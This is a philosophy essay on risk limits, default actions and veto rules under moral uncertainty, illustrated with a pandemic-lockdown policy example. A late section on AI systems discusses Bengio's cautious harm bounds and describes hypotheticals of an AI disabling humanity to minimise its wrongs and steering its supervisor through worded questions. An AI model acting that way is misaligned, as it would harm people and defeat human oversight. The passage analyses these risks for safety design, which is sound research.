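The threshold view permits an act only if its probability of violating a moral constraint is below some limit between zero and one. For example, the limit might be 0.1% for killing an innocent person, with other limits for other constraints. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) report in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that people often suggest such limits for applying strict moral rules under uncertainty. They warn that letting the limit rise with the act's benefits could turn the theory into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

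A risk below the limit has no effect on the test. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring sufficiently improbable possibilities "discounting". One known weakness is that the result can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 3% chance of hospital collapse in the north and a 3% chance in the south, but no chance of both. If the government treated these as separate catastrophes, each would pass a 5% limit even though the total chance of collapse is 6%. The definition of *qᵢ(a)* avoids this by counting together all the outcomes that fall below a theory's threshold.

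Whether acts pass a limit on the probability of catastrophe can depend on how they are grouped. Suppose the limit is 5% and a health ministry is considering ten measures, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each measure passes on its own, but the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, nearly twice the limit. The first five measures would pass as a package, at 4.9%, but adding the sixth raises the total to 5.9%. So the ministry may adopt all ten if it considers them one at a time, but not if it considers them together.

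The joint risk depends on how the separate risks are related. It would still be 1% if all ten measures relied on the same vaccine and would fail together, but 10% if no two of them could fail at once. A ministry that knows only the separate figures therefore doesn't know whether the package passes.

Jackson and Smith (2006) raise this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their main example, two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. The moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never someone who is endangering others by accident, and you don't know which kind of skier either of them is. If each has an independent probability *p* of being innocent, the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*². With *p* at 4%, this is 7.84%. So if the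 limit on the probability of killing an innocent person is 5%, you may shoot either skier but not both. Assessing each shot separately would allow you to shoot both, but a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet would still be over the limit. It would be odd if the number of bullets decided whether the killing was permissible.

Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two actions is appropriate whether or not you do the other, then it is appropriate to do both. Any fixed limit strictly between zero and one seems to violate this principle.

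### Two replies to Jackson and Smith

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the limit should apply to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, and the pair is not a further person who could complain about the 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent. So on their view you may shoot both, whether you use one bullet or two.

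The problem returns when several risks fall on one person. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing a drug that might do harm. If each drug carries an independent 2% risk of harm, each is within a 5% limit, but the full course of treatment carries a 5.9% risk and exceeds it. The reply also works only if duties are owed to particular people. If the duty is to avoid harming anyone at all, the total risk matters again.

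According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Huemer also objects that a limit for each person favours spreading risk widely. This seems to me the most damaging objection for public policy. With a 5% limit, a government could expose 1,000 people to a 4.9% risk of death each, with about 49 deaths expected, but could not expose one person to a 5.1% risk. A limit for each person also suits only theories whose catastrophes are wrongs done to individuals, so it doesn't help with the collapse of a health service.

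Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, takes the opposite approach and applies the limit to combinations of acts. In a procedure resembling the exclusion procedure, you first eliminate every option whose probability of violating a prohibition is above the limit, then choose among the rest, perhaps by maximising expected utility. With the skiers, the first step eliminates shooting both, and the second presumably leads you to shoot one. This is consistent, but you abandon ten people whom a second marksman, facing only the other skier, could have saved.

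Lee-Stronach shows that the first step can also eliminate every option. A doctor must treat thirty patients. Each has a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. One rule forbids harming a patient, and a second forbids using the drug more likely to do harm. An option is eliminated if its chance of breaking either rule is above 95%. If everyone gets drug A, the chance that all thirty respond is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the chance of harming someone is about 96%. Giving anyone drug B certainly breaks the second rule. Every option fails, although giving everyone drug A is obviously right.

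With 28 patients, the same treatment would have a 94.8% chance of harming someone and would pass. Each patient's care is no worse in the larger group, but a limit on the chance of harming at least one person gets harder to meet as a decision covers more people, and a national government's decisions cover millions.

### Tarsney's argument for a limit of one half

Tarsney derives a probability limit from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice that deontologists have no special reason to reject. This is meant to answer the objection that such limits are arbitrary, because there seems to be no reason to accept a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbid a 28% chance.

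One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each possible score or better, and more likely to do so for some score. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket still dominates, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2. There seems to be no reason to choose a dominated option, since the other option is at least as likely to reach any score one hopes for.

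Suppose you have tickets to a big game but vaguely remember promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. You can't contact her. Apart from any promise, painting scores 5 and the game scores 20. You are sure that valid promises bind absolutely, so Tarsney gives keeping one a score of plus infinity and breaking one a score of minus infinity. If the probability that you promised is *p*, painting has a probability *p* of scoring plus infinity and 1 − *p* of scoring 5. The game has a probability *p* of scoring minus infinity and 1 − *p* of scoring 20. To test for dominance, we compare the two options' chances of reaching each score or better.

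| Score reached or exceeded | Painting, *p* = 0.5 | Game, *p* = 0.5 | Painting, *p* = 0.49 | Game, *p* = 0.49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| +∞ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Painting dominates the game exactly when *p* is at least 0.5, because it is then at least as likely as the game to reach every score. This limit comes from the row for 20, where painting's probability is *p* and the game's is 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.49, for example, the game is more likely to reach 20, so painting no longer dominates.

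The infinities only rank the outcomes. Scores of 9,001 and −9,001 would give the same result, so the argument also works for a theory that treats promises as very weighty but not absolute. It works for moral doubt as well. The table stays the same if you know that you agreed to help Petunia, but you did so from a hospital bed under a strong painkiller and are unsure whether such a promise binds.

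The argument assumes you know how good the other outcomes would be. If your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose would score −10, the probability that the game scores at least 20 falls to 2/3 × (1 − *p*). Painting then dominates once *p* reaches 0.4.

The argument also assumes, more importantly, that keeping a promise is enormously good, just as breaking one is enormously bad. If painting scored 5 whether or not you had promised, it could never reach 20. The game could reach 20 unless you were certain to have promised, so painting would not dominate at any probability below 1. This makes the argument less useful for catastrophe thresholds, since merely avoiding a disaster usually isn't enormously good. Tarsney notes that one of the two assumptions is enough if you are also uncertain enough about other things that affect the value of your options. The probability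 limit can then fall arbitrarily close to zero. It can also be stricter for graver violations and more lenient when the safe option requires a large sacrifice.

Without that extra uncertainty, the argument gives the same limit for a white lie and for killing an innocent person. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't be relaxed about a 49% chance of punishing someone innocent, and treats one half as a minimum standard to which deontologists may add stricter principles. So 0.5 is the most lenient defensible limit in the cases the argument covers. The right limit for a catastrophe is surely far lower, but we can't work out how much lower from dominance alone.

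### Why Tarsney's answer on combined risks is imperfect

Tarsney answers Jackson and Smith with a principle called Minimalism. It holds that the possible scores and their probabilities determine what to do in each choice, and that whether a combination of choices is permissible depends only on whether its parts are. The principle is motivated by the fact that deontologists typically forbid telling a lie now, even if it would save you from telling five equally wrong lies later. If they refuse to trade off violations across choices, their theories plausibly don't score combinations of choices.

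On this view you may shoot both skiers, even with one bullet. You still face two choices, because you could have shot either skier alone. Tarsney compares this to a machine with one button that sends a friend a white lie, another that steals $1,000 for charity, a third that does both and a fourth that does neither. Pressing the third button carries out two decisions in a single movement.

But suppose you can't shoot the skiers separately and must either hit both with one bullet or let all twenty people die. Now there is only one choice, and its risk is above the limit. So you are allowed to shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot each alone, although the shot and its consequences are the same. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive and counts it as a real drawback. Similarly, a health minister who could adopt each of the ten measures separately is allowed to adopt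 them all, but a parliament that must accept or reject the whole package is not allowed to pass it.

Tarsney argues that an absolutist must accept an odd conclusion somewhere in a series of cases. The first is an act that saves ten people for certain but carries a 1% risk of killing an innocent person. If one person may do this, then a thousand people may each do it separately, although the chance that someone innocent dies is about 99.996%. If they may, then one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, then all at once, then with a single button that triggers all thousand acts, and then with that button as the only way to perform them. In the next case, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and in the last, the agent also knows their names. The agent may then knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist denies. Each step looks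 small, so stopping anywhere seems arbitrary. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is where the thousand choices become one.

### Lee-Stronach's results

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks whether any theory with absolute constraints could do better, and sets five conditions:

- the theory classes every morally relevant act as permissible or impermissible;
- some acts are permissible despite carrying a chance of violating a constraint;
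- some acts are impermissible although they are not certain to violate one;
- morally equivalent acts in equivalent situations get the same verdict, including when they are the same conduct under different descriptions;
- in a forced choice between two equally good acts, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

The impossibility results concern theories that judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, not by comparison with the alternatives. To meet the first three conditions, such a theory must place a fixed limit on some measure of risk. It then can't meet the fourth, because permissible risks can accumulate until they match a forbidden one. (The proof also assumes that a moral consideration always contributes the same amount, whatever else is true of the act.) The theory can't meet the fifth condition either. If the limit is 5% and the only options carry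 risks of 6% and 60%, it forbids both, although the first is clearly less wrongful.

A veto based on an absolute threshold and a fixed risk limit is a rule of this kind. The government could meet the fifth condition by adding a rule for cases where no option passes, but then whether an option is permissible would depend on its alternatives. To get round the fourth condition, it would have to decide which description of its conduct counts, for example by applying the limit to a ministry's whole programme for the year. Tarsney finds such a risk budget implausible for individuals, because one person could take a risk that another could not, just because the second had used up their allowance. I think it is much less strange for an institution, which already plans its spending by the year. The one-year period would still be a convention, but it would stop officials from getting a dangerous policy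 through by splitting it into small parts.

Lee-Stronach also considers theories that compare the available acts. Maximising expected moral value won't protect an absolute constraint if goods always add up in the same way, because enough good will outweigh any finite penalty for a violation. Two other kinds of theory can meet all five conditions and keep the constraint.

One approach ranks acts by how well they respect the constraint and considers other goods only to break ties. Even the slightest difference in the risk of a violation then outweighs any amount of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausibly fanatical, and in practice it seems close to setting the limit on the risk of a violation at zero.

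The other kind caps the value of the benefits that can be weighed against a wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person scores −1,000. Killing an innocent person for certain is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10% of doing so can be, if it saves enough lives. The limit depends on the size of the benefits, so benefits worth 50 would justify a risk of up to 5%.

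To explain why saving one person should count for less because others have been saved too, Lee-Stronach says that doing good may only have its full moral value if it doesn't wrong anyone, and connects this to Kant's claim that a good will is the condition of every other good. This explains why a benefit might be worth less when someone commits a wrong to obtain it, but less clearly why it should be worth less as the number of beneficiaries grows.

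The ceiling also leaves part of Jackson and Smith's problem unsolved. Suppose ten acts each carry a 1% risk of killing a different innocent person and each bring benefits worth 30. Each act has an expected penalty of 10, so each is worth doing. Together they have an expected penalty of 100, and the ceiling prevents their combined benefits from exceeding that. Lee-Stronach accepts that this approach needs a principled way to decide whether to evaluate single acts or whole sequences.

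### Expected scores and the probability of catastrophe

Lee-Stronach's fixed limit could apply to a measure of risk other than probability, such as an act's expected value. A theory could therefore screen options by comparing each option's expected score with *tᵢ*. This test and the probability test give the same result when an option's outcome is certain, but they can give different results when it isn't.

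Suppose the social justice threshold is 15, as before, and the risk limit is 5%. A partial lockdown has a 90% chance of scoring 22 and a 10% chance of scoring 2, so its expected score is 20, as in the original table. An alternative plan that relies on an untested vaccine has a 96% chance of scoring 16 and a 4% chance of scoring −100. These probabilities and outcomes are illustrative.

| Option | Expected social justice score | Chance of scoring below 15 | Test by expected score | Test by probability |
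| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial lockdown | 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 2 = 20 | 10% | passes | fails |
| Vaccine plan | 0.96 × 16 + 0.04 × (−100) = 11.36 | 4% | fails | passes |

The test by expected score lets a good chance of success make up for a possible catastrophe. A deontologist may object, and Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* rejects multiplying value by probability. The expected-score test also needs the gaps between scores to be meaningful, so a theory that only ranks outcomes can't use it. The test by probability needs only a threshold in the ranking, and its results stay the same under any rescaling that moves the threshold with the scores.

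But the probability test doesn't measure how bad the catastrophe is. The vaccine plan would still pass if its worst outcome scored −1,000,000. A government could partly fix this by setting several limits for each theory, for example 5% for outcomes below 15 and 1% for outcomes below −50. The vaccine plan would then fail. Tarsney warns that making constraints sensitive to both the probability and the seriousness of a violation pushes deontologists towards expected values. Adding more and more limits would have much the same effect. With only two or three, the government could still explain each as a judgement about which disasters it must make especially unlikely.

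## Choosing the default action

Using risk limits as well as thresholds gives each option more ways to fail, so it is more likely that none will pass. The default action is meant for that situation. It is exempt from the tests, so at least one option remains available. It is also the baseline for default-relative thresholds and, in bargaining versions of the procedure, the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement.

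An action can be a good fallback but a poor baseline, or the other way around. The decision-maker should be able to carry out a fallback at short notice and without anyone's permission, and it shouldn't itself be a disaster. A baseline only has to be a fair point of comparison. A country's existing health policy, for example, might be a fair baseline for judging reforms but a terrible fallback when a new virus arrives.

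### Four candidates

Suppose a government has imposed a partial lockdown through an emergency order, which expires on Friday unless ministers renew it. They could name any of these as the default:

- **Doing nothing.** Ministers sign nothing, the order lapses, and from Saturday there is no lockdown.
- **Continuing the current policy.** Ministers renew the order, and the partial lockdown goes on.
- **Handing the decision back.** Ministers refer the question to parliament, which needs two weeks to debate it.
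- **Taking the reversible option with the smallest effects.** Which option this is depends on how ministers measure effects.

Doing nothing differs from continuing the current policy here only because the order has an expiry date. Without one, doing nothing would keep the partial lockdown in place. So a government that names "doing nothing" as its default leaves the choice of policy to whoever drafted the order.

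Handing the decision back is natural for a junior official, or for an AI system with a human supervisor. But some policy has to apply during the two weeks of debate, so the government still needs another default. Refusing to decide also hurts anyone who needed an answer sooner.

Reversibility is a better criterion for choosing the default action. One of the criteria for acceptable risk that van de Poel lists is the extent to which the people responsible can reverse, repair or compensate for the risk's bad effects. D'Alessandro similarly argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that we can usually undo an AI safety measure but not human extinction, so someone unsure which moral principles are correct should favour safety until they know more.

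In the lockdown case, reversing a policy doesn't reverse its effects. A government can lift a full lockdown in a day, but restaurants that went bankrupt stay closed, and children don't get back the months of school they missed. A government with no lockdown can impose one next week, but the infections from this week will remain. Reversibility seems to favour full lockdown when we compare a policy that can be lifted with deaths that can't be undone, rather than comparing the effects of both policies.

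### Measuring impact

Which option has the smallest effects depends on what we compare the options with. If we compare them with what would happen if the government did nothing, then doing nothing has no effect by definition, however many people die. If we compare them with life before the pandemic, a lockdown that keeps most people alive might count as the smaller change.

We also have to decide which effects count, and the criteria in van de Poel's list differ on this. Some concern harm, others concern lost freedom or autonomy, and another concerns whether a policy gives officials arbitrary power over people's safe options. A full lockdown might lead to the fewest deaths but restrict freedom the most.

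We could try to avoid the disagreement by measuring an option's impact separately under each theory, as the distance it moves that theory's score. Suppose the partial lockdown is the current policy. The table shows how far each alternative would move each score, up or down.

| Change from partial lockdown to | Utilitarian | Social justice | Libertarian | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lockdown | 20 | 10 | 55 | 85 |
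| Full lockdown | 30 | 30 | 5 | 65 |

Full lockdown has the smaller total, but adding the columns treats a point on one theory as equal to a point on another. Halving the libertarian scores doesn't change the theory, but it changes the totals to 57.5 for no lockdown and 62.5 for full lockdown, which makes no lockdown the smaller change. The totals also count improvements as impact, such as the 55-point rise in the libertarian score from moving to no lockdown. If we count only losses, using the original scores, the totals are 30 for no lockdown and 35 for full lockdown.

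Deciding which option changes least requires a moral judgment about how much each change matters. That judgment brings back the exchange rates between theories that thresholds were meant to avoid. A government would do better to name a specific default action and defend it openly, as it should with its thresholds.

### When abstaining looks safe on every theory

In some decisions none of this seems to matter, because one can abstain. Guerrero's *Don't Know, Don't Kill* describes Douglas, who is thinking of killing a pig for dinner. Douglas has tried hard to work out whether pigs have a moral status that would make this wrong, and still doesn't know. He could eat plenty of other food that he would enjoy and knows is permissible to eat. He kills the pig anyway because he likes the taste.

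Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame and defends a general principle: if you know that you don't know whether a living organism has significant moral status, you are blameworthy for killing it unless you believe that something of substantial moral significance compels you to. The principle concerns blame, so Douglas would still be blameworthy if pigs turned out not to have that status. Guerrero mentions limiting the principle to credences between, say, 0.35 and 0.65, but sees no good reason for such precision. With a credence floor of 0.1, as in the lockdown example, the exclusion procedure would be stricter than that version.

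Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, imagines Frank, the dean of a medical school, who can carry out some research by plan A or plan B. Plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are convinced that plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank trusts the committee and has no time to study the question himself. If he chooses plan A to save some paperwork, he seems to care too little about the risk of doing something terrible. The exclusion procedure also rules out plan A if Frank's credence that it is catastrophic is about 0.4, which is well above the floor. Plan B remains because it passes on every view.

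Moller argues that the risk of doing wrong gives us a reason to abstain, but not always a decisive one. Nobody has to ruin their life to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial wrong. The strength of the reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much we would lose by abstaining, how responsible we are for facing the choice, and whether abstaining carries a moral risk of its own. Moller thinks vegetarianism carries no such risk, because no view seems to forbid avoiding meat. With euthanasia, capital punishment and the redistribution of income, abstaining is also risky, because there are serious moral arguments on both sides.

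Governments can rely less on abstention than individuals can. Moller argues that a woman deciding whether to have an abortion usually has a moral reason against it, though not necessarily a decisive one, because few views hold that she is required to have one. But a legislator who bans abortion places enormous burdens on other people, which is deeply wrong if abortion is permissible. A lockdown likewise places the burdens of the government's caution mostly on people who did not make the decision.

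MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, doubts that abstaining is free of objections even in the private cases. Some writers call vegetarianism a dominant option, meaning it is at least as good as eating meat on every view and better on some. MacAskill replies that we should consider all of a person's reasons, including prudential ones. On a view on which eating meat isn't wrong, the pleasure makes it the better choice, so vegetarianism doesn't dominate. MacAskill thinks the dominance argument will almost never apply.

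Moral issues also interact, so an option that seems safe on one issue may be risky on another. MacAskill uses a 2016 estimate that about $3,200 can do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. If a strict vegetarian diet cost only $1.53 a week extra, the difference would add up to that amount over 40 years. Vegetarian diets are often cheaper, but ruling out meat could never save money for someone who would otherwise eat whatever cost least. On a theory that requires us to spend our spare money on saving lives, choosing the supposedly safe diet might therefore be seriously wrong.

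These replies weaken the case for a default less than they weaken a dominance argument, because a default only has to avoid being catastrophic, not be the best option on some theory. Missing a pleasant dinner is not a catastrophe on any credible view. The $3,200 is more troubling, since letting someone die might well be a catastrophe. But a theory that counted every such failure as a catastrophe would also rule out most of what people in rich countries buy, which suggests that its threshold is too high.

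### The Paralysis Argument

If a theory mainly forbids causing harm, then doing nothing at all might seem the safest default. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, show how far this thought can lead. They argue that ordinary constraints against harm, together with the long-run effects of ordinary acts, imply that we should do as little as possible with our lives. They regard this conclusion as absurd and offer it as a problem for theories with such constraints. The argument runs as follows:

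1. Almost any act affects who will exist. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. An act that alters 700,000 days of people's lives, however slightly, has probably changed a conception.
2. The people who come to exist will harm some people and benefit others, and so will their descendants. An average American motorist has three or four crashes in a lifetime, and about three crashes in 1,000 are fatal. At that rate, roughly one extra motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. But other fatal crashes won't happen, because the people who would have caused them were never born.
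3. You have no more reason to expect these distant harms if you go out than if you stay at home, and the same is true of the benefits.
4. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. Philosophers call this the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing.
5. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why you may not drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five others who are drowning.
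6. The reasons for providing a benefit are no stronger than the reasons for allowing one. If you could save one person with a vial of medicine, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved.
7. Acting turns distant harms from things you allow into things you do, which makes them count for more. The distant benefits gain no such extra weight. So these effects give you a reason to stay still.

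Suppose, for illustration, that doing a harm counts as −3, allowing one counts as −1, and a benefit counts as +1 whether you provide it or allow it. If a distant effect is equally likely to be a harm or a benefit, its expected value is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −1 if you act, and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 if you stay still. Each such effect therefore makes acting worse than staying still by 1. If a trip to the supermarket were worth 50 on this scale, more than 50 such effects would outweigh it.

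MacAskill and Mogensen think one person's actions could eventually cause and prevent thousands or even millions of fatal accidents. The argument also applies to saving a child's life, which has far more unforeseeable effects than a trip to the shop because the child will go on to have children and affect strangers.

The calculation multiplies values by probabilities, which some deontologists, such as Tenenbaum, reject. But an example supports the same conclusion without arithmetic. In it, you can roll a pair of enchanted dice. A total below the average saves someone's life, any other total kills someone, and you get a dollar for rolling. Most people who accept constraints against harm would presumably say you shouldn't roll, and driving to the supermarket is much like rolling.

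### Replies to the argument

James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee are normally irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that foreseeability has to be a matter of probability, and that no single cut-off will do. Suppose you are about to press a button for some modest benefit, and the probability that it will kill one person is just below the cut-off. If you then learn that it has the same probability of killing a million people, you should surely think again.

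Other objections deny that we *do* the distant harms at all. One is that harms don't count as ours when they come about through other people's choices. But an arms dealer should refuse to supply a murderous dictator, even if a competitor will make the sale. Another is that the chain of events is too long and obscure. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press a button knowing that someone in the front row will die as a result, you have killed that person, however little you know about how the box works.

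The non-identity problem provides another objection. On one common account, an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it, so it can't harm those who would never have existed otherwise. But the supermarket trip also affects people who would have existed anyway, such as the victims of the extra drivers. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone affected by an act owes their existence to it.

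Staying still also may not always count as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have done more than allow a death. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case different, so they aren't fully confident that their argument recommends immobility. If it doesn't, they suspect it recommends something nearly as bad, such as following every impulse and never making a plan.

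The most useful reply for public policy appeals to risk. A trip to the supermarket makes nobody worse off in expectation, since its distant effects are as likely to help any given person as to harm them. So perhaps nobody can reasonably complain about it. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's version of this reply, on which the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand.

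MacAskill and Mogensen reject the appeal to risk because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it. The case also counts against Unruh's principle. But the judgement that using the ambulance is wrong seems much less secure than the judgement that driving to the shops is permissible, so anyone forced to give up one of them should probably give up the one about the ambulance.

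MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another response. The argument applies only when an act's foreseeable benefits are small compared with its distant effects, which isn't true of acts that aim to improve the distant future, such as work to prevent a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. A person who accepts the constraints could therefore escape paralysis by devoting their whole life to such work. They admit that this is extremely demanding. It also wouldn't justify an ordinary trip to the shops.

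The argument gives reason for caution both about making inaction the default and about letting a theory veto acts. It doesn't show that inaction is harmless. People still die in car crashes if you stay at home, though under the theory you merely allowed their deaths. Now suppose a theory counts causing a death as catastrophic even if nobody could have foreseen it. Almost any act will then have a probability of catastrophe close to 1, far above any sensible risk limit. If doing nothing were the default and exempt from that limit, we would choose it almost every time.

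The government could avoid this by testing only the risk that an option adds compared with the default, so that option *a* passes if *qᵢ(a)* − *qᵢ(d)* ≤ *rᵢ*. Unforeseeable deaths are as likely with the default as without it, so they cancel out. This works for a theory that counts all deaths, whatever their cause. It doesn't help with a theory that counts only the deaths the government causes, because under such a theory doing nothing may have a near-zero probability of catastrophe. That theory's supporters would need something like Unruh's principle, under which a harm counts only if the act raised somebody's risk of suffering it.

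### Exempting the default or testing it

In the lockdown example, the government has the most credence, 0.5, in the social justice theory. Doing nothing is the most obvious default, but it scores 10 on that theory, below the threshold of 15, so it is a catastrophe by that theory's standard. The table uses the original thresholds of 25, 15 and 3 to compare a default that is exempt from the tests with one that must pass them like every other option.

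| Default | Theories that would veto it | Permissible set if exempt | Permissible set if tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lockdown | Social justice | No lockdown, partial lockdown | Partial lockdown |
| Partial lockdown | None | Partial lockdown | Partial lockdown |
| Full lockdown | Utilitarian, libertarian | Partial lockdown, full lockdown | Partial lockdown |

If the default is tested like any other policy, it makes no difference which policy the government names as the default. Exempting it is hard to justify, because that lets a catastrophic option back in alongside one that is acceptable on every theory. Even a theory with a credence of 0.5 couldn't veto the default, although a theory with a credence of 0.1 could veto any other policy.

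The theories' scores should already reflect any moral difference between harming people and allowing them to die, so this difference doesn't justify exempting the default. If abandoning vulnerable people were much less serious than harming them under the social justice theory, the option of no lockdown would have a higher score under that theory. Exempting the default because a government that does nothing only allows people to die counts the distinction twice, and imposes it on theories in which it has no weight.

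An exempt default also gives supporters of the theories that favour it a reason to set stricter thresholds. If no lockdown is the default, libertarians can leave the government with only their favourite option by raising their threshold enough to eliminate partial lockdown. If full lockdown were the default, supporters of the social justice theory could do the same by raising their threshold from 15 to 21. Partial lockdown, which scores 20, would then fail, leaving only full lockdown, which scores 50.

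A conditional exemption seems better, where the government tests the default like any other option and readmits it only if nothing passes. With the original thresholds, partial lockdown is then the only permissible option, whichever default the government named. Libertarians would still have an incentive to set strict thresholds, because they could eliminate partial lockdown and bring back no lockdown as the default. Being the only option left also doesn't make a default acceptable.

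The government can reduce these problems by choosing a default that is likely to pass. It has to choose before it knows what it will face, and doing nothing is a reasonable default against mild flu but a terrible one against plague. It could therefore choose a rule instead of a single policy, such as no restrictions while hospitals have spare beds and a partial lockdown once they are nearly full.

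### Inaction as a default for AI systems

Researchers have debated much the same question about AI systems. One proposal gives a system a list of conditions that any acceptable plan must meet. For example, the plan must bear almost no resemblance to causing destruction, displeasing the system's supervisor or changing the system's own motivation. If no plan meets every condition, the system does nothing. Its designers hard-code this "no operation" as always acceptable, so the default is exempt from the conditions.

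In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a related rule, under which an AI system would keep track of every plausible hypothesis that explains its data and reject an action if any of them predicts that it would cause major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an action that passes this test should be safe.

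This resembles a veto with a credence floor, but the hypotheses are mainly about how the world works rather than which moral theory is right. The two kinds of uncertainty still overlap, because Bengio also wants the system to consider all plausible interpretations of "harm".

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee. Each member has a different theory that fits the data, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their predictions is risky because the correct member may be in the minority. The committee can instead act on the highest estimate of the probability of harm, which the true probability can't exceed. But some theories are less plausible than others, so the formal version uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm as the bound.

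Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 0.1 and predicts a 40% chance. The average prediction is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, which would pass a 5% limit. The cautious theory is the one with the larger product of probability and predicted harm. Here the products are 0.009 and 0.04, so the system uses the second theory's estimate of 40% and rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, the true probability of harm will eventually be no higher than the cautious theory's estimate, provided that the system initially gave the true theory some probability.

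The proof relies on data gradually favouring the true theory over its rivals. As the rivals become implausible, they stop blocking actions, so a system that is too cautious at first can become less cautious. Moral theories don't make predictions that observations could refute in the same way, so a government can't expect their vetoes to disappear as it collects more data.

Bengio's rule rejects actions but doesn't specify a fallback for when it has rejected them all. If the fallback is to do nothing, that can be harmful too. For example, the system could never pull a lever that would kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Comparing the world with and without its intervention would help only partly, because a system that still required near certainty before acting would do nothing in cases where acting had much lower expected harm.

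Supporters of a "no operation" default accept that it makes a system unsuitable for emergencies, so the system shouldn't control an electricity grid, a car or a burning aeroplane. It could still do valuable work without urgent deadlines, such as inventing technology or helping to design a safer successor. When every plan looked unacceptable, it could gather evidence or ask its supervisor. Its designers would have to stop it from wording its questions in ways that steer the supervisor's answers, perhaps by having it send raw data for people to inspect.

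This is a sensible answer as long as people can choose the system's tasks. It becomes weaker once a society depends on AI for many urgent jobs, because inaction could itself be catastrophic. If a cautious system keeps doing nothing, its developers will also be tempted for commercial reasons to relax its limits until it does something useful, and they may relax them too far.

D'Alessandro describes a more disturbing possibility, that an AI which gives great weight to avoiding harm might not stay inactive. Suppose it treats creating new people as wrong, because their lives will contain suffering, and predicts that humans will use it to help create vast numbers of them. If it aims to minimise the number of wrongs it will ever commit, it might disable humanity now to prevent that. To guard against this, designers would have to make inaction a fallback for when the system's other plans fail, and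 never a goal it takes steps to secure.

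## Forming the permissible set by vetoes and votes

After setting thresholds, risk limits and a default, a government still has to decide which theories' verdicts can rule out an option. The veto rules below are ordered from strict to lenient, and they apply to the default as to any other option. The illustrations use thresholds of 25, 15 and 3, and each policy's outcome is certain unless stated otherwise.

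### Unanimity

Under unanimity, an option is permissible only if it meets the threshold of every theory in which the government has any credence. In the lockdown case, all three theories have a veto, so only partial lockdown is permissible.

The rule needs a list of theories but no exact credences. A cabinet that can't agree whether libertarianism deserves a credence of 0.1 or 0.3 can still apply it. This is an advantage if van de Poel is right that credences don't capture all moral uncertainty. Officials may also be unsure how to frame a problem, for example whether a policy imposes a risk on other people. The framing affects which theories are relevant, and that question is separate from which theory is right.

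The weakness of vetoes is that adding a theory to the list can shrink the permissible set but never enlarge it. Suppose an adviser persuades ministers to give credence 0.01 to a theory on which closing any shop is catastrophic. That theory vetoes partial lockdown, the only option still permissible, and leaves the set empty. Letting very improbable theories veto options is a form of fanaticism, and most people who like the idea of vetoes will want some protection against it.

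### A limit on the total credence in catastrophe

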